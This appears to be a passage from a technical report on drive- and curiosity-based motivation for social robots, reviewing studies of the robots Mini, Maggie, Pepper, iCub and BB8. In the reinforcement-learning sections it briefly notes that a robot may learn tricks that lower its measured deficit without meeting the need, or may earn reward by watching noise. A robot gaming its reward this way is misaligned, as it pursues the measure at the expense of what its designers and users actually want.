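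A game set the interaction drive to zero, where it stayed for a minute before growing again. It took another 100 seconds to reach the threshold, so Mini could start asking for a new game 160 seconds after the last one. A person's arrival added five points to the motivation to play and took five from the motivation to rest, shifting the balance towards play by ten points. Without an arrival, the same shift would have taken 250 seconds, because the rest drive grew almost as fast as the interaction drive.

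Mini therefore had to detect where the person was. Its depth camera reached only 1.5 metres, and at that range a seated person's head was often out of view. The software classed a person as near if it detected the outline of a torso, and as far away if it detected a face. It accepted a position only if more than two thirds of the last 15 readings supported it. When someone seemed to move between near and far, Mini waited ten seconds to check whether they had.

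Mini learned for itself which action served which need. It tried actions more or less at random for 330 minutes with one student, who could move freely around the room, and learned from the effect on its drives, using a method described in the next section. It learned that when interaction was its dominant need, it should call out to the student if he was far away or absent, and start a game if he was near. When rest was dominant, it learned to sleep regardless of where he was.

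Maroto-Gómez and colleagues measured Mini's "wellbeing", which is 100% when every drive is at zero and 0% when every drive is at its maximum. It averaged 67.65% during learning and 90.35% in the 40 minutes afterwards. This shows that the system worked, but random actions are easy to beat, and the team didn't compare the learned behaviour with a few hand-written rules. The measure also covers only the robot's needs, so it doesn't show whether the student enjoyed himself. He usually came when Mini called, and the team notes that with someone who never wanted to play, Mini might have learned to sleep most of the time.

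### Stopping the robot from switching back and forth

Suppose the person in the example is cooking and keeps walking in and out of the living room. Each time they come in, company outweighs energy by 0.16 and the robot turns towards them. Each time they leave, energy outweighs company by 0.04 and the robot turns back to its charger. It could spend the whole evening going back and forth, draining its battery and satisfying neither need.

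The designer can prevent this by requiring a lead of 0.10 before the robot switches to a different need. Suppose the robot is on its way to the charger when a person comes in. The need for company now leads by 0.16, so the robot switches to it. When the person leaves, the need for energy leads by only 0.04, so the robot keeps looking for them. It will not switch again, however often they come and go.

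The size of the bonus determines how large the lead must be. The robot flips back and forth only if company leads by enough when the person is in the room and energy leads by enough when they are out of it. These two leads always add up to the bonus of 0.20, so they cannot both exceed 0.10. Requiring a lead of half the bonus therefore prevents the flipping, whatever the levels of the two needs, except when both leads are exactly 0.10.

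Mini's ten-second wait filters out errors in perception, but it would not help with a cook who actually leaves the room for a minute at a time.

Requiring a lead also delays some switches that the robot should make. Suppose the person leaves and doesn't come back, and driving around raises the energy drive by 0.20 an hour while the social drive grows by 0.10. The energy drive starts 0.04 ahead and gains 0.10 an hour on the social drive, so the robot searches an empty house for 36 minutes before the lead is large enough for it to go and charge. If the two drives grew at the same rate, it would search until the battery was flat. The robot therefore needs a fixed battery level at which it goes to charge regardless of its other motivations.

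The threshold can also make the robot break off in the middle of its greeting, because the social deficit drops below 0.50 as soon as a conversation begins and the formula then gives a motivation of zero. Mini avoided this because its drive fell only after it had played a game. The home robot can use the two limits from the previous section, starting a conversation at 0.50 and letting the need compete until it falls to 0.20. If the energy drive stays at about 0.54, it gains the required lead after 26 minutes, when the social deficit has fallen to 0.24. The robot therefore leaves four minutes earlier than it would with a full battery.

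Paplu, Mishra and Berns (2022), in *Real-time Emotion Appraisal with Circumplex Model for Human-Robot Interaction*, give the humanoid robot ROBIN a similar pair of limits. The satisfaction of its motive to interact rises by 0.003 per step while the person looks at the robot and falls by 0.02 per step while they look away. The robot drops the motive when satisfaction reaches 0.9 or −0.8. If satisfaction starts at zero, the person must look at the robot for 300 steps to satisfy the motive, but the robot gives up after they look away for only 40. ROBIN can therefore keep interacting with an interested person who glances away, but soon leaves an uninterested one alone.

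### Actions that only make satisfaction possible

After choosing a need, the robot must still choose what to do. Ethologists distinguish consummatory behaviour, such as eating, which satisfies a need, from appetitive behaviour, such as searching for food, which only makes satisfaction possible. For the home robot, conversation satisfies the need for company, while approaching someone creates the chance of a conversation.

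The difference matters because appetitive actions bring no immediate benefit and may make the deficit worse. Driving to the charger, for example, uses power, so a robot that always chose the action with the best immediate effect on its needs would never go there.

A newer version of Mini uses hand-written rules to connect the two kinds of behaviour. In *Context-Awareness and Biologically Inspired Behaviour Based on Attention Mechanisms*, García-Martínez, Maroto-Gómez and colleagues (2026) gave it simulated hunger, thirst and boredom, each on a scale from 0 to 100 with a threshold of 30. Left alone, Mini becomes bored enough to act after 5 minutes, thirsty enough after about 8 and hungry enough after 12.5. If it doesn't have the object it needs, such as a teddy bear when it is bored, it asks for one. When the user provides the object, Mini accepts it and the deficit disappears. Mini rejects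 food when it isn't hungry. A time-out stops it from continually repeating the same request.

García-Martínez and colleagues showed 133 people online videos of two Mini robots with the same needs. One could see nearby objects, so it named the object it needed, told the user where to find it, and looked and pointed at it. The other made generic requests and moved at random. Participants rated the first robot as more sociable and animated, and less disturbing. Because both robots had needs, the study shows that asking clearly helps, but it doesn't test whether having needs does.

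### Simulated hormones

Under the rules described so far, a given deficit and a given stimulus always produce the same motivation. The roboticist Lola Cañamero added simulated hormones, which allow priorities to shift with circumstances. A simulated hormone is a number that changes in response to events or deficits and affects other parts of the control system, often several at once. According to *A Bio-Inspired Dopamine Model for Robots with Autonomous Decision-Making*, Cañamero's early work on a simulated newborn included versions of dopamine and epinephrine (adrenaline).

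*Learning Goal-based Movement via Motivational-based Models in Cognitive Mobile Robots* (Berto, Costa and colleagues, 2023) describes agents by Cañamero and her co-workers that cannot sense their deficits directly. Instead, a deficit releases a hormone, and the agent works out what it needs from the hormone level. In this line of work, hormones also affect what an agent pays attention to and how intensely it acts. *Hormonal Modulation of Perception in Motivation-Based Action Selection Architectures* treats hormones as a second-order control that adjusts the system computing the motivations, which in turn select the behaviour.

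The home robot could use a hormone to respond to rejection. For example, a hormone level h could jump to 0.9 when someone says "not now" and then fade over an hour, with the bonus for seeing a person set to 0.20 × (1 − h). Just after the rejection, the bonus would be only 0.02. If this happened at 20:00, the need for company would score 0.52 and the need for energy 0.54, so a robot already heading for its charger would keep going even with someone in the room. As the hormone fades, the bonus would rise back to 0.20.

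A hormone can also move a need's target. In *[Social] Allostasis* (2025), simulated agents eat food or touch one another to keep two internal variables in range. Simulated cortisol and oxytocin shift the targets of the agent's needs in response to its surroundings and social situation. Regulation by changing targets is called allostasis. A robot with a lower target for company would need less of it even when alone, whereas a smaller bonus affects only how it responds to people it can see.

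Experiments with these models mostly concern survival rather than life with people. In *Hedonic quality or reward?*, Lewis and Cañamero tested a small humanoid robot that had to find red balls for food and green balls for drink. They modelled pleasure as a hormone, which helped the robot keep its needs in range even when the hormone's release was unrelated to satisfying a need. Berto and colleagues found in simulation that an agent ignored pleasure when its survival was at risk. Neither result shows that a hormone would make a robot a better companion.

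Hormones also give the designer more settings to get wrong. *Simulated Dopamine Modulation of a Neurorobotic Model of the Basal Ganglia* (2024) reports that a robot moved more slowly as the experimenters reduced its simulated dopamine. An owner who saw only a slow robot would be unlikely to guess why. A robot with a simpler system can more easily explain what it is doing.

### Counting the person's needs too

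*Self-Explaining Social Robots* (Stange, Hassan and colleagues, 2022) describes a system developed at Bielefeld University that lets the humanoid robot Pepper give such explanations. The system gives Pepper five needs of its own: certainty, energy, social contact, relaxation and entertainment. It also represents the user's needs for contact and rest. All seven needs range from 0 to 1 and grow steadily, but events can also change them. For example, the robot's need for social contact rises when it detects a person.

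The Madrid rule picks the strongest motivation and then looks for an action to serve it. Stange and colleagues' robot instead compares whole plans, each consisting of one or more behaviours such as greeting someone or going to charge. It predicts what every need would be at the end of a plan, allowing for the effects of the behaviours and for growth in the meantime. It then gives the plan a score:

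f = w₁n₁² + w₂n₂² + … + w₇n₇²

Each n is the predicted level of a need and each w is its importance. The robot chooses the plan with the lowest score, carries out the first behaviour in it and plans again later. Because it looks ahead, it can choose an action that brings no benefit itself but makes a useful one possible. Squaring the levels gives priority to the most pressing needs. Cutting a need from 0.8 to 0.6 lowers the score by 0.28, while cutting one from 0.3 to 0.1 lowers it by only 0.08.

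The person's needs can tip the choice. Take the home robot at 20:00 again, with someone in the room, and suppose that a chat lowers both the robot's need for company and the person's need for contact by 0.30, or to zero if they are already lower. Charging lowers the energy need by 0.40. With equal weights, and ignoring growth and all other needs, the scores are:

| Person's need for contact | Score after a chat | Score after charging | Choice |
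|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.63 | Chat |
| 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.28 | Charge |

The Madrid rule would send the robot over to the person in both cases. Counting the person's needs improves the decision only if the robot estimates them well. In Stange and colleagues' system, the person's needs are variables inside the robot that grow at preset rates, and the weights are the same for every user. The robot could therefore calculate a high "need for contact" for someone who has had visitors all day. The robot also has five needs to the user's two, so unless the designer weights the user's two heavily, the robot may start a conversation mainly to meet its own needs.

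The system also limits repetition by excluding previously selected behaviours from new decisions for 30 seconds. It limits rapid switching by replanning only when it has finished a behaviour or its needs have risen significantly.

### Asking the robot why

Each time the robot chooses a behaviour, it records the choice and its current need levels. If the user asks what it is doing, it names the action. If they ask why, it names the intention, such as establishing contact with them. If they ask for more detail, it adds a need and describes its level as "high", "medium" or "existent".

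This explanation simplifies the decision. The robot names the need that the chosen behaviour affects most, but it chose the plan by adding up the effects on all seven needs. In the example above, the robot chose chatting over charging because of the person's need for contact, yet it might mention only its own need for company.

Stange and colleagues tested the system with 12 people, one at a time, in a laboratory furnished as a living room. They asked each person to get to know the robot, find out what it was doing and why, and question it if they liked. One session failed for technical reasons. The other 11 lasted about seven minutes on average, and eight of those participants had never interacted with a social robot. The robot chose its own behaviour, but the experimenters told the system when a person was present and manually raised the robot's need for energy.

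The participants asked for explanations 29 times, and the robot recognized 16 of these requests. Nine of the 16 came when it had no current action or goal to report, so it answered truthfully but unhelpfully that it was doing nothing or had no goal. For the other seven, about a quarter of all the requests, it explained something it was doing.

On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the robot's explanations 5.27 for being understandable, but only 4.0 for helping them understand why it behaved as it did. They rated the behaviour itself 5.18 for being surprising, and their rating of how understandable it was did not differ reliably from the midpoint of 4. The study had no comparison group without explanations, so it is unclear whether the explanations helped. People did ask the robot for reasons, and it often failed to answer.

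Many of the questions came when the robot drove away from the person. The dialogue software, rather than the robot's needs, had triggered this movement directly, so the robot had no recorded reason for it. Seven participants said it was irritating when the robot stretched or moved away without notice. A robot that switches needs during an encounter should at least announce that it is leaving to charge. It should also record what caused its reflexes as well as its deliberate choices, and be able to explain what it did a minute ago. Stange and colleagues plan similar extensions.

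### When a person asks for something else

A person may want the robot to do something that none of its needs calls for. *A biologically inspired decision-making system for the autonomous adaptive behavior* (Maroto-Gómez, Castro-González and colleagues, 2023) describes the later version of Mini, whose needs control its behaviour only when nobody is ready to interact. Once someone is, Mini offers them a choice of activities or suggests one based on their preferences. To change an activity, the person touches Mini's right shoulder, and it asks whether they want to continue or stop.

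ROBIN's motives have a fixed ranking, with obeying humans first, followed by self-preservation, social motives and entertaining itself. An active motive suppresses all those below it. Taken literally, this ranking would make ROBIN carry out an order that damages it.

A designer could instead enter requests into the competition as motivations, but then a strong enough need could outrank a request, which a need for company should never do. If a request counted as 0.80, a robot with a social drive of 0.65 and a person in view would have a motivation of 0.85, so it would keep chatting to someone who had just asked it to fetch their glasses.

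An empty battery is different because it can make the task impossible. Before it sets off, the robot should check that it has enough power to fetch the glasses and return to its charger. If it doesn't, it should explain the problem and offer to go after charging. If the trip takes two minutes and the battery can cover it, the robot shouldn't refuse because its energy drive is at 0.54.

The hardest request for a robot with a social need to handle is to be left alone, because obeying means avoiding the contact that would meet the need. Suppose a person says "not tonight" at 20:00 and the robot obeys. If its deficit stops growing until morning, it is still 0.50 at 06:30, and the robot approaches the first person who comes down to breakfast. The designer can prevent this by having a refusal lower the deficit to 0.20, which delays the next attempt until 09:30. The robot should still record each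 refusal and each time it gives up seeking company.

Putting requests first works for a single request from one person. It doesn't cover conflicting requests, as when one family member calls the robot over and another sends it away, or lasting requests, such as keeping the hall clear, which become missions.

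## Learning from needs and from curiosity

Mini, the Madrid group's desktop robot, learned which actions met its needs through reinforcement learning. In this method, a robot tries actions and receives a number, called the reward, after each one. Over many attempts, it learns to choose the actions that bring the most reward in the long run.

The designer has to decide what earns a reward. In most of the work surveyed in *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (Akalin and Loutfi, 2021), a person rewards or guides the robot, for example by pressing a button, touching a sensor or smiling. But people give less feedback as they get bored, and they praise more readily than they punish. A robot with needs can instead calculate its own reward from the change in its deficits.

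### Reward as progress towards the target

The neuroscientists Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed a way to calculate such a reward, which they called homeostatic reinforcement learning. They treat each deficit as a distance along its own axis, so a robot with no unmet needs sits at the origin. With a social deficit s and an energy deficit e, the robot's distance from its target state is

D = √(s² + e²)

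and the reward for an action is the reduction in that distance:

r = D(before) − D(after)

At 20:00 the home robot had a social deficit of 0.50 and an energy deficit of 0.54. Suppose a talk lowers the social deficit by 0.30 and leaves the energy deficit unchanged.

| Social deficit | Distance before | Distance after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 → 0.20 | 0.736 | 0.576 | 0.16 |
| 0.90 → 0.60 | 1.050 | 0.807 | 0.24 |

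The same talk earns 50% more reward when the robot has gone longer without company. The two deficits can be drawn on a map, with the social deficit running east, the energy deficit running north, and home at the point where both are zero. At 20:00 the robot is 0.50 east and 0.54 north of home. Talking moves it 0.30 west, which doesn't bring it much closer because the larger deficit is in energy, which talking doesn't reduce. From 0.90 east, home is more nearly due west, so the same move shortens the distance by more.

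A low battery therefore makes company less valuable. With a full battery, the talk would earn the whole 0.30 from either starting point, so company would no longer be worth more after deprivation. Keramati and Gutkin's general formula avoids this by raising each deficit to a power n and taking the m-th root of the sum. If n is 3 and m is 2, a robot with a full battery earns 0.26 for the talk from 0.50 and 0.39 from 0.90.

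If company is worth more to a lonely robot and the designer rewards only the conversation itself, the robot gains by staying away from people until its social deficit is high. Counting the time between conversations removes this incentive. While the deficit grows from 0.50 to 0.90, the distance grows by 0.31, which the robot records as a negative reward, and the talk then earns back only 0.24.

The Madrid robots use a simpler reward. According to Akalin and Loutfi, a robot's wellbeing is an ideal value minus a weighted sum of its drives, and the reward is the change in wellbeing. With a weight of 1, the reward for the talk is always 0.30, however lonely the robot is. The robot still acts on urgent needs first, because it uses the motivation formula in the previous section to choose a need before it uses its learned values to choose an action. This makes the robot easier to explain, since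 the formula determines when it seeks company and the learned values determine how.

Both formulas count only the robot's own deficits, unless the designer links them to someone else's, as a later section describes. They don't penalize the robot for boring a listener as long as its deficit falls. The robot will also learn any trick that lowers the measured deficit without meeting the need, a problem discussed in the section on what people want.

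### Learning to take the first step

Approaching a person leaves the social deficit where it was, so it earns no reward of its own. Mini and other robots from the Madrid group learn its value with a method called Q-learning. The robot stores a number, Q, for each combination of a situation and an action. Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017), in *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*, give the rule for updating it:

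new Q = old Q + α × (r + γ × best next Q − old Q)

The learning rate α sets how much one experience changes the number. The discount γ sets how much weight later rewards get, and "best next Q" is the value of the best action in the next situation.

Suppose α is 0.5, γ is 0.9 and all the values start at zero. The home robot's first talk earns a reward of 0.16, which raises the value of talking to someone nearby to 0.08. The next time the robot drives up to a person, it receives no reward, but the value of approaching still rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.08 = 0.036, because approaching led to a situation where the best action, talking, is worth 0.08. If every talk keeps earning 0.16, the value of talking climbs towards 0.16 and the value of approaching towards 0.144.

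To find good actions, the robot must also try some that look bad, which in a home means behaving oddly in front of people. Mini experimented in a separate period, and its learning rate gradually fell during that period and was zero afterwards. This protects the owner from further experiments, but it also means the robot will not learn that a new owner dislikes games.

Akalin and Loutfi identify people's time as a major constraint on training. Long sessions bore people and wear out the hardware. Training in simulation is faster, but the designer then has to model how people react, which is much of what the robot was supposed to learn. One team needed 14 days of interaction data to teach the humanoid robot Pepper when to wait, look at someone, wave or offer a handshake.

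### Maggie's life in the laboratory

The Madrid group also built Maggie, a social robot that lived in a laboratory with a music player, a docking station and people. It learned what to do with each of them to keep its wellbeing high.

Maggie had to learn about several objects at once, and the number of situations grows quickly with each added object. If the robot can stand in four relations to each of three objects, such as near or far, there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations, and it has to try its actions in all of them. The group's method, Object Q-learning, considers each object separately, which leaves only 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 situations.

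The drawback is that the robot can overlook side effects. For example, driving to the music player may take the robot away from the person it was about to talk to. The Madrid group therefore adjusted the learned values to account for how an action affects the robot's relation to the other objects.

In one version, Maggie also had a motivation the group called fear, which did not come from a deficit and sent the robot to a safe state when something might damage it. When a user who occasionally hit the robot was around, the robot did not update its social motivation. A need for company gives a robot a reason to approach people in general, so Maggie needed something else to keep it away from a particular person.

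Akalin and Loutfi point out that the studies of Maggie and Mini report how the learning progressed but not how people would perceive the resulting behaviour. Maggie is good evidence that a robot operating among real objects and people can learn which actions meet its needs.

### Motives without a fixed target

A robot that learns only from its deficits has nothing left to learn from once its battery is full and it has had enough company. But animals and people often explore even when they lack nothing. Scheunemann (2020), in *Autonomous and Intrinsically Motivated Robots for Sustained Human-Robot Interaction*, traces this objection to the psychologist Robert White, who argued in 1959 against Hull's theory that drives such as hunger explain what we do.

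Moerland and colleagues distinguish intrinsic motivation from rewards that depend on some particular thing in the world. A robot can get a reward for charging only where there is a charger, but it can get a reward for learning anywhere, because that reward depends on what the robot has already experienced. Some authors, including Akalin and Loutfi, also count homeostatic rewards as intrinsic motivation, because the robot calculates them itself.

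| Motive | What earns the reward | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Situations the robot has seldom met | It collects trivial differences |
| Surprise | Errors in its predictions | It fixates on noise |
| Competence gain | Improvement at predicting or doing something | It practises useless skills |
| Predictive information | Varied readings that it can predict from earlier ones | It moves in elaborate ways for no purpose |

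These motives are never fully satisfied. A closed cupboard is new until the robot looks inside, and then the reward for looking fades and something else becomes more attractive. After charging and talking, the home robot could explore the hall, where it might discover a door that sticks before it needs to go through.

Surprise is the easiest of these rewards to calculate, but also the easiest to earn without learning anything. If a television shows static, the robot can never predict the next picture, so it could earn a reward by watching it forever. Competence gain solves this problem by rewarding a fall in the prediction error instead of the error itself. If the robot's error for the static is 0.9 today and 0.9 tomorrow, it earns nothing. If its error for a rolling ball falls from 0.9 to 0.2, it earns 0.7, and once it can predict the ball, it moves on to something else.

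A curious robot can get better at things that aren't worth doing. It could become very skilled at switching a lamp on and off when its owner might have preferred it to learn to find their glasses. Intrinsic rewards don't depend on what things mean to people, which is also why the same formula works on very different robots. The designer has to steer the robot toward being useful, for example by also rewarding useful tasks or by letting it explore only when nobody needs it. A curious home robot also needs quiet hours, because it always has a motivation to act.

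Rewarding a robot for correct predictions is another way to avoid noise. Akalin and Loutfi describe a version of the handshaking Pepper that predicted whether a person would make eye contact, smile or shake hands after each of its actions. It received a reward of 1 if all three predictions were right and −0.1 if all were wrong. The team tested a policy trained with this reward, random actions and its earlier method in a public place, each on a different day, and the evaluators found the new policy the most human-like. The team also found that Pepper behaved more acceptably when the penalties for partly wrong predictions were smaller. Harsh penalties would favour safe predictions, and the safest is that nothing will happen if the robot waits.

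### Predictive information

The toy robot in the next set of experiments used predictive information, which combines a reward for variety with one for predictability. Scheunemann, Salge and colleagues (2021), in *Human Perception of Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction*, define it as the information that a robot's past sensor readings give about its future ones. If only the last reading matters, the formula is

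I = H(next) − H(next | last)

H(next) measures how varied the readings are, in bits. H(next | last) measures how uncertain the next reading remains given the last one. Suppose a sensor has four possible readings.

| Pattern of readings | Variety | Remaining uncertainty | Predictive information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Random among all four | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |
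| Alternating between two | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Cycling through all four | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |

A robot scores well if it produces many different sensor readings by moving in ways whose consequences it can predict. A robot that sits still or watches static scores zero.

A robot's sensors strongly influence which movements it explores. Scheunemann and colleagues explain that a ball-shaped robot with a rotation sensor will try spinning in both directions at different speeds. If it can also sense forward acceleration, it starts to explore how spinning and rolling go together, although the designer specifies neither movement.

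The robot has two small neural networks, one that turns sensor readings into movement and one that predicts the next readings. It adjusts both continuously to increase its predictive information. To run on a small computer, the method looks back only two time steps and assumes that prediction errors are small and follow a bell curve. It also assumes that the noise doesn't depend on what the robot does. With these simplifications, the learning rule works largely by amplifying small variations in the robot's movement.

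When a person pushes the robot, some of these assumptions no longer hold. Scheunemann and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the robot's behaviour stays varied. The exact formula does not reward noise, but the simplified one guards less well against this, so a designer should choose and filter the sensors carefully.

### Meeting a curious BB8

Marcus Scheunemann came to this method through his work at the University of Hertfordshire with children with autism. He wanted a robot that was predictable enough to make the children comfortable and varied enough to interest them, and he ended up adjusting its settings for each of 20 children. A robot that generated its own behaviour might make those adjustments unnecessary.

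He and his colleagues ran three studies with a Sphero BB8, a toy version of the ball-shaped robot from *Star Wars*. A two-wheeled vehicle inside the ball makes it roll, and a magnet keeps its head on top. They chose a simple robot because people expect a humanoid to see, speak and gesture like a person. Each participant met every version of the robot in their study, in varying order, and filled in the same two questionnaires after each one.

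The main measure was Warmth. The team was interested in it because people judge one another largely by warmth and competence, and treat people better when they find them warm. The questionnaire that measures Warmth asks people to rate from 1 to 7 how well words such as "happy", "social" and "compassionate" describe the robot. It also measures Competence and Discomfort. The other questionnaire asks them to rate from 1 to 5 how humanlike, animated, likeable, intelligent and safe the robot seems.

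#### Sixteen people and an open edge

*Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction* (Scheunemann, Salge and Dautenhahn, 2019) reports the first study. Sixteen people, mostly computer scientists with a lot of experience with robots, spent about ten minutes with each of two versions of a robot. Both versions started with the same networks, which the team had trained using predictive information. The adaptive version kept updating its networks, while the reactive version responded to its sensors without learning anything new.

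The robot moved around a table with a small hill, a pit and one open edge, and the participants had to stop it from falling off. The team had hoped people would think the robot came to the open edge to approach them. Only one person mentioned that it might be seeking attention, and others thought it kept trying to fall off. The team had also set the adaptation rate high enough for the robot to escape the pit within 20 seconds, and this fast adaptation made its behavior hard to predict. Some participants preferred the steadier reactive version.

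None of the differences in the ratings was statistically significant. The adaptive robot's Warmth and Discomfort ratings both tended to be higher, and participants rated the reactive robot as somewhat more intelligent. Scheunemann writes in the thesis summary that all three studies found significantly higher Warmth for the adaptive robot, but this one did not.

#### Twenty-four people and a wand

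For the second study, the team enclosed a small round table with a foam wall and gave people a wand for nudging the robot. The 24 participants spent about five minutes with each version, and their only task was to find out whether the two behaved differently. This gave them a reason to pay attention without suggesting that the robot had a job it could fail at.

The adaptive robot scored 0.83 points higher for Warmth, a large effect. People also rated it as more humanlike, animated and likeable, and these differences were statistically significant. Ratings for Competence and intelligence barely differed, so people did not find it warmer merely because they thought it was cleverer.

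However, the two versions also moved differently. The reactive robot used Sphero's built-in balancing software, which kept it upright and rolling forwards. The adaptive robot controlled its wheels directly, so it could also reverse and wobble. Most participants said the two robots behaved very differently, but a wobbling ball may look more alive whether or not it is learning.

#### Thirty-six people and a replay

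The third study, in Scheunemann's thesis, removed this difference. The new comparison robot controlled its wheels directly and changed its networks over time, but it replayed changes recorded in an earlier session. It appeared to adapt, but its changes did not depend on the person in front of it. The team also added a sensor that detected how close the wand was.

Thirty-six people, nine of whom had been in an earlier study, spent about five minutes with each of three versions of the robot: adaptive with the new sensor, adaptive without it, and replaying with it. The experimenter didn't know which version was running. People found the adaptive and comparison robots much more alike than in the second study, and found them equally animated.

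The table gives the results for Warmth. An effect size r of about 0.1 is small, 0.3 is medium and 0.5 is large. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the type of robot had no effect on the ratings.

| Adaptive robot compared with | People | Effect on Warmth (r) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive robot, open table | 16 | 0.32 | 0.366 |
| Reactive robot with different motion control | 24 | 0.555 | 0.007 |
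| Replaying robot, both with the new sensor | 36 | 0.328 | 0.049 |
| Replaying robot, only the replaying one using the sensor | The same 36 | 0.144 | 0.389 |

The clearest comparison is between the two robots that used the new sensor, because they differed only in whether they adapted to what was happening. The adaptive robot scored 0.42 points higher for Warmth. Scheunemann concludes that intrinsic motivation is the main cause of the effect, but the evidence is weak. The p-value is only just below the usual limit of 0.05, and the result would not be significant after a standard correction for the study's three comparisons of Warmth. The effect was also much smaller than in the second study, which suggests that some of the earlier difference came from the way the robots moved.

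People liked the adaptive robot without the new sensor significantly more than either of the others. They found the adaptive robot with the sensor warmest, but did not find it significantly more likeable than the replaying one. The team had not predicted that adding one sensor to a very simple robot would change people's impressions in this way.

#### Which robot people would choose again

At the end of the third study, participants said which robot they would like to meet again. Thirteen picked the adaptive robot with the sensor, 11 the adaptive robot without it and 7 the replaying robot, while 5 had no preference. Of the 31 people who made a choice, 24 picked an adaptive robot. That is not statistically significantly more than the 21 or so expected by chance, since two of the three robots were adaptive.

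In *Warmth and Competence to Predict Human Preference of Robot Behavior*, Scheunemann, Cuijpers and Salge (2020) tested, apparently with the same group of people, whether participants chose the robot they had rated highest. Ratings of Warmth and Competence were both significantly related to the choice. Knowing which robot someone found warmest removed about 18% of the uncertainty about which one they would pick, compared with about 14% for Competence and only 6% for Likeability.

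This gives some support to using Warmth as a measure, since it helps predict which robot people want to meet again, though most of the uncertainty about their choice remained. The same people also gave the ratings and made the choice within about an hour, so someone who simply enjoyed one session more might have given that robot a high rating and chosen it for the same reason.

Designers can learn little from the three studies about a robot in a home. The participants were mostly university staff and students, and they met the robot for a few minutes because a researcher had asked them to. Scheunemann wanted to find out whether curiosity could sustain interaction over time, but none of the studies measured how long people would choose to stay with the robot, which he lists as future work.

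BB8 also never started an interaction in the sense used here. It explored its own sensor readings, and people affected that exploration only by changing the readings. A curious robot meant to approach people needs a motive that people can satisfy.

### The iCub's reasons to ask and to tell

*iCub-HRI* (Fischer, Puigbò and colleagues, 2018) describes software that gives the iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot with 53 joints, two such motives: a "drive for knowledge acquisition" and a "drive for knowledge expression". Both are needs in this report's sense because each has a target range.

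The need to acquire knowledge leads the iCub to ask a person about the things around it, such as what an object is called. It can also learn the names of people and of its own body parts. The need to express knowledge leads it to tell the person what it has learned, while pointing and looking at the object. This keeps the interaction going and lets the person check what the robot knows and correct mistakes, such as calling a cup a ball.

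To ask a sensible question, the robot has to identify which objects are present and which of them the person is attending to. Its software recognizes and tracks the objects and scores how noticeable each one is. An object's score rises when it speeds up. It also rises when the person's hand comes near, which is a simple way to detect pointing. All the modules share one memory, so the robot can use a name it learned in conversation when it later has to pick up the object.

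Fischer and colleagues cite earlier studies in which such needs made inexperienced users more accepting of the robot. Their own article presents the software and a tutorial, so it is better evidence that the two needs can run on a real robot than that people enjoy the robot's questions.

Giving curiosity a target range sets a point at which the robot knows enough for the time being, which novelty and surprise do not. Suppose a designer sets the knowledge deficit to the share of visible objects that the robot cannot name and uses the same limits as for company, so that the robot starts asking at 0.50 and stops at 0.20. If the robot cannot name three of the five objects on a table, the deficit is 0.60. One answer lowers it to 0.40 and a second to 0.20, so the robot does not ask about the last unknown object for now.

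This rule works less well when someone comes home with the shopping. If they put 20 unfamiliar items on the table next to the five the robot now mostly knows, the deficit rises to 21/25, or 0.84, and the robot needs 16 answers to bring it down to 0.20. The designer can limit the number of questions per visit, or let the robot find out some names by itself.

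## Starting an interaction with a person

When the home robot's social deficit reaches 0.50, the robot has a reason to look for company, but it still has to work out who is at home, whether they have time to talk and how to ask them. Getting from the need to a conversation takes seven steps, each of which tends to fail in a different way.

| Step | Usual failure | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Find a person | The robot misses someone, or mistakes a television for company | It searches an occupied room, or greets a newsreader |
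| Judge whether they are available | It picks someone who is busy | They give short answers and keep looking back at what they were doing |
| Approach visibly | It comes from behind, or arrives too late | They jump, or have already left |
| Open | They don't realise it is talking to them | They look round for someone else, or walk on |
| Make the need understood | They can tell it wants something, but not what | They guess, or change the subject |
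| Accept refusal | It recognises only a spoken "no" | It repeats itself while they turn away |
| Withdraw | It stays too long, or leaves without a word | They make an excuse to get away, or ask where it is going |

If each of the first five steps works 90% of the time, only 59% of attempts lead to a conversation in which the person understands what the robot wants. The robot should record which step it reached in each attempt, because a designer who knows only that an attempt failed can't tell which step to fix.

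### Approaching shoppers

A group that included Ishiguro studied the early steps of an interaction in a shopping centre and first presented the work in 2009. In *How to Approach Humans?*, Satake, Kanda and colleagues (2010) explain that they started with a simple approach and learned from its failures. Some shoppers didn't notice the robot even when it spoke to them. Others noticed it but weren't sure whether it was trying to start a conversation.

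A shopper who hasn't noticed the robot needs to see it coming, while one who is unsure whether it is addressing them needs a clear sign that it is. *A Robot that Approaches Pedestrians* (2012) describes a planner that provides both. The planner looks for a target while people are still at "public" distance, which the anthropologist Edward Hall defined as more than about 3.7 metres away. It predicts where each person is going and chooses someone who doesn't seem busy and whom the robot can reach from the front. Once the robot is within "social" distance, it identifies the person's reaction and turns its body in response.

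Predicting where a person will walk matters because they keep moving while the robot approaches. If a shopper walks at 1.2 metres per second and the robot takes five seconds to drive to where they are now, it arrives 6 metres behind them and has to start the conversation from there.

The simple method succeeded in 35.1% of attempts and the new one in 55.9%, which is a large improvement but still leaves many failures. The figures compare whole methods, so they don't show how much of the gain came from approaching people better and how much from choosing people who were easier to approach, though choosing well is also useful for a robot that interrupts people.

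A home robot has far fewer people to choose from. If the only person at home is on the phone, the robot has to wait, however strong its need is. It could stop in the doorway where the person can see it, look at them for ten seconds, and leave if they don't look back. If it tries again 20 minutes later, its deficit will have grown only from 0.50 to about 0.53, so it can easily wait. It also meets the same people every day, so it can learn when they are usually free. But a person it annoys has to keep living with it, whereas a shopper can walk away.

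### What happens after people notice

Robots that stay in one place and hope to attract people give an idea of how many drop out at each step. *Service Robots in a Bakery Shop* (2022) reports on a robot outside a shop entrance. The percentages in the study imply roughly these numbers of people:

| Stage | People | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the shop | 12,461 | |
| Stopped at the robot | 375 | 3.01% |
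| Spoke to it | 218 | 58.08% |
| Talked with it about the shop's products | 80 | 36.92% |

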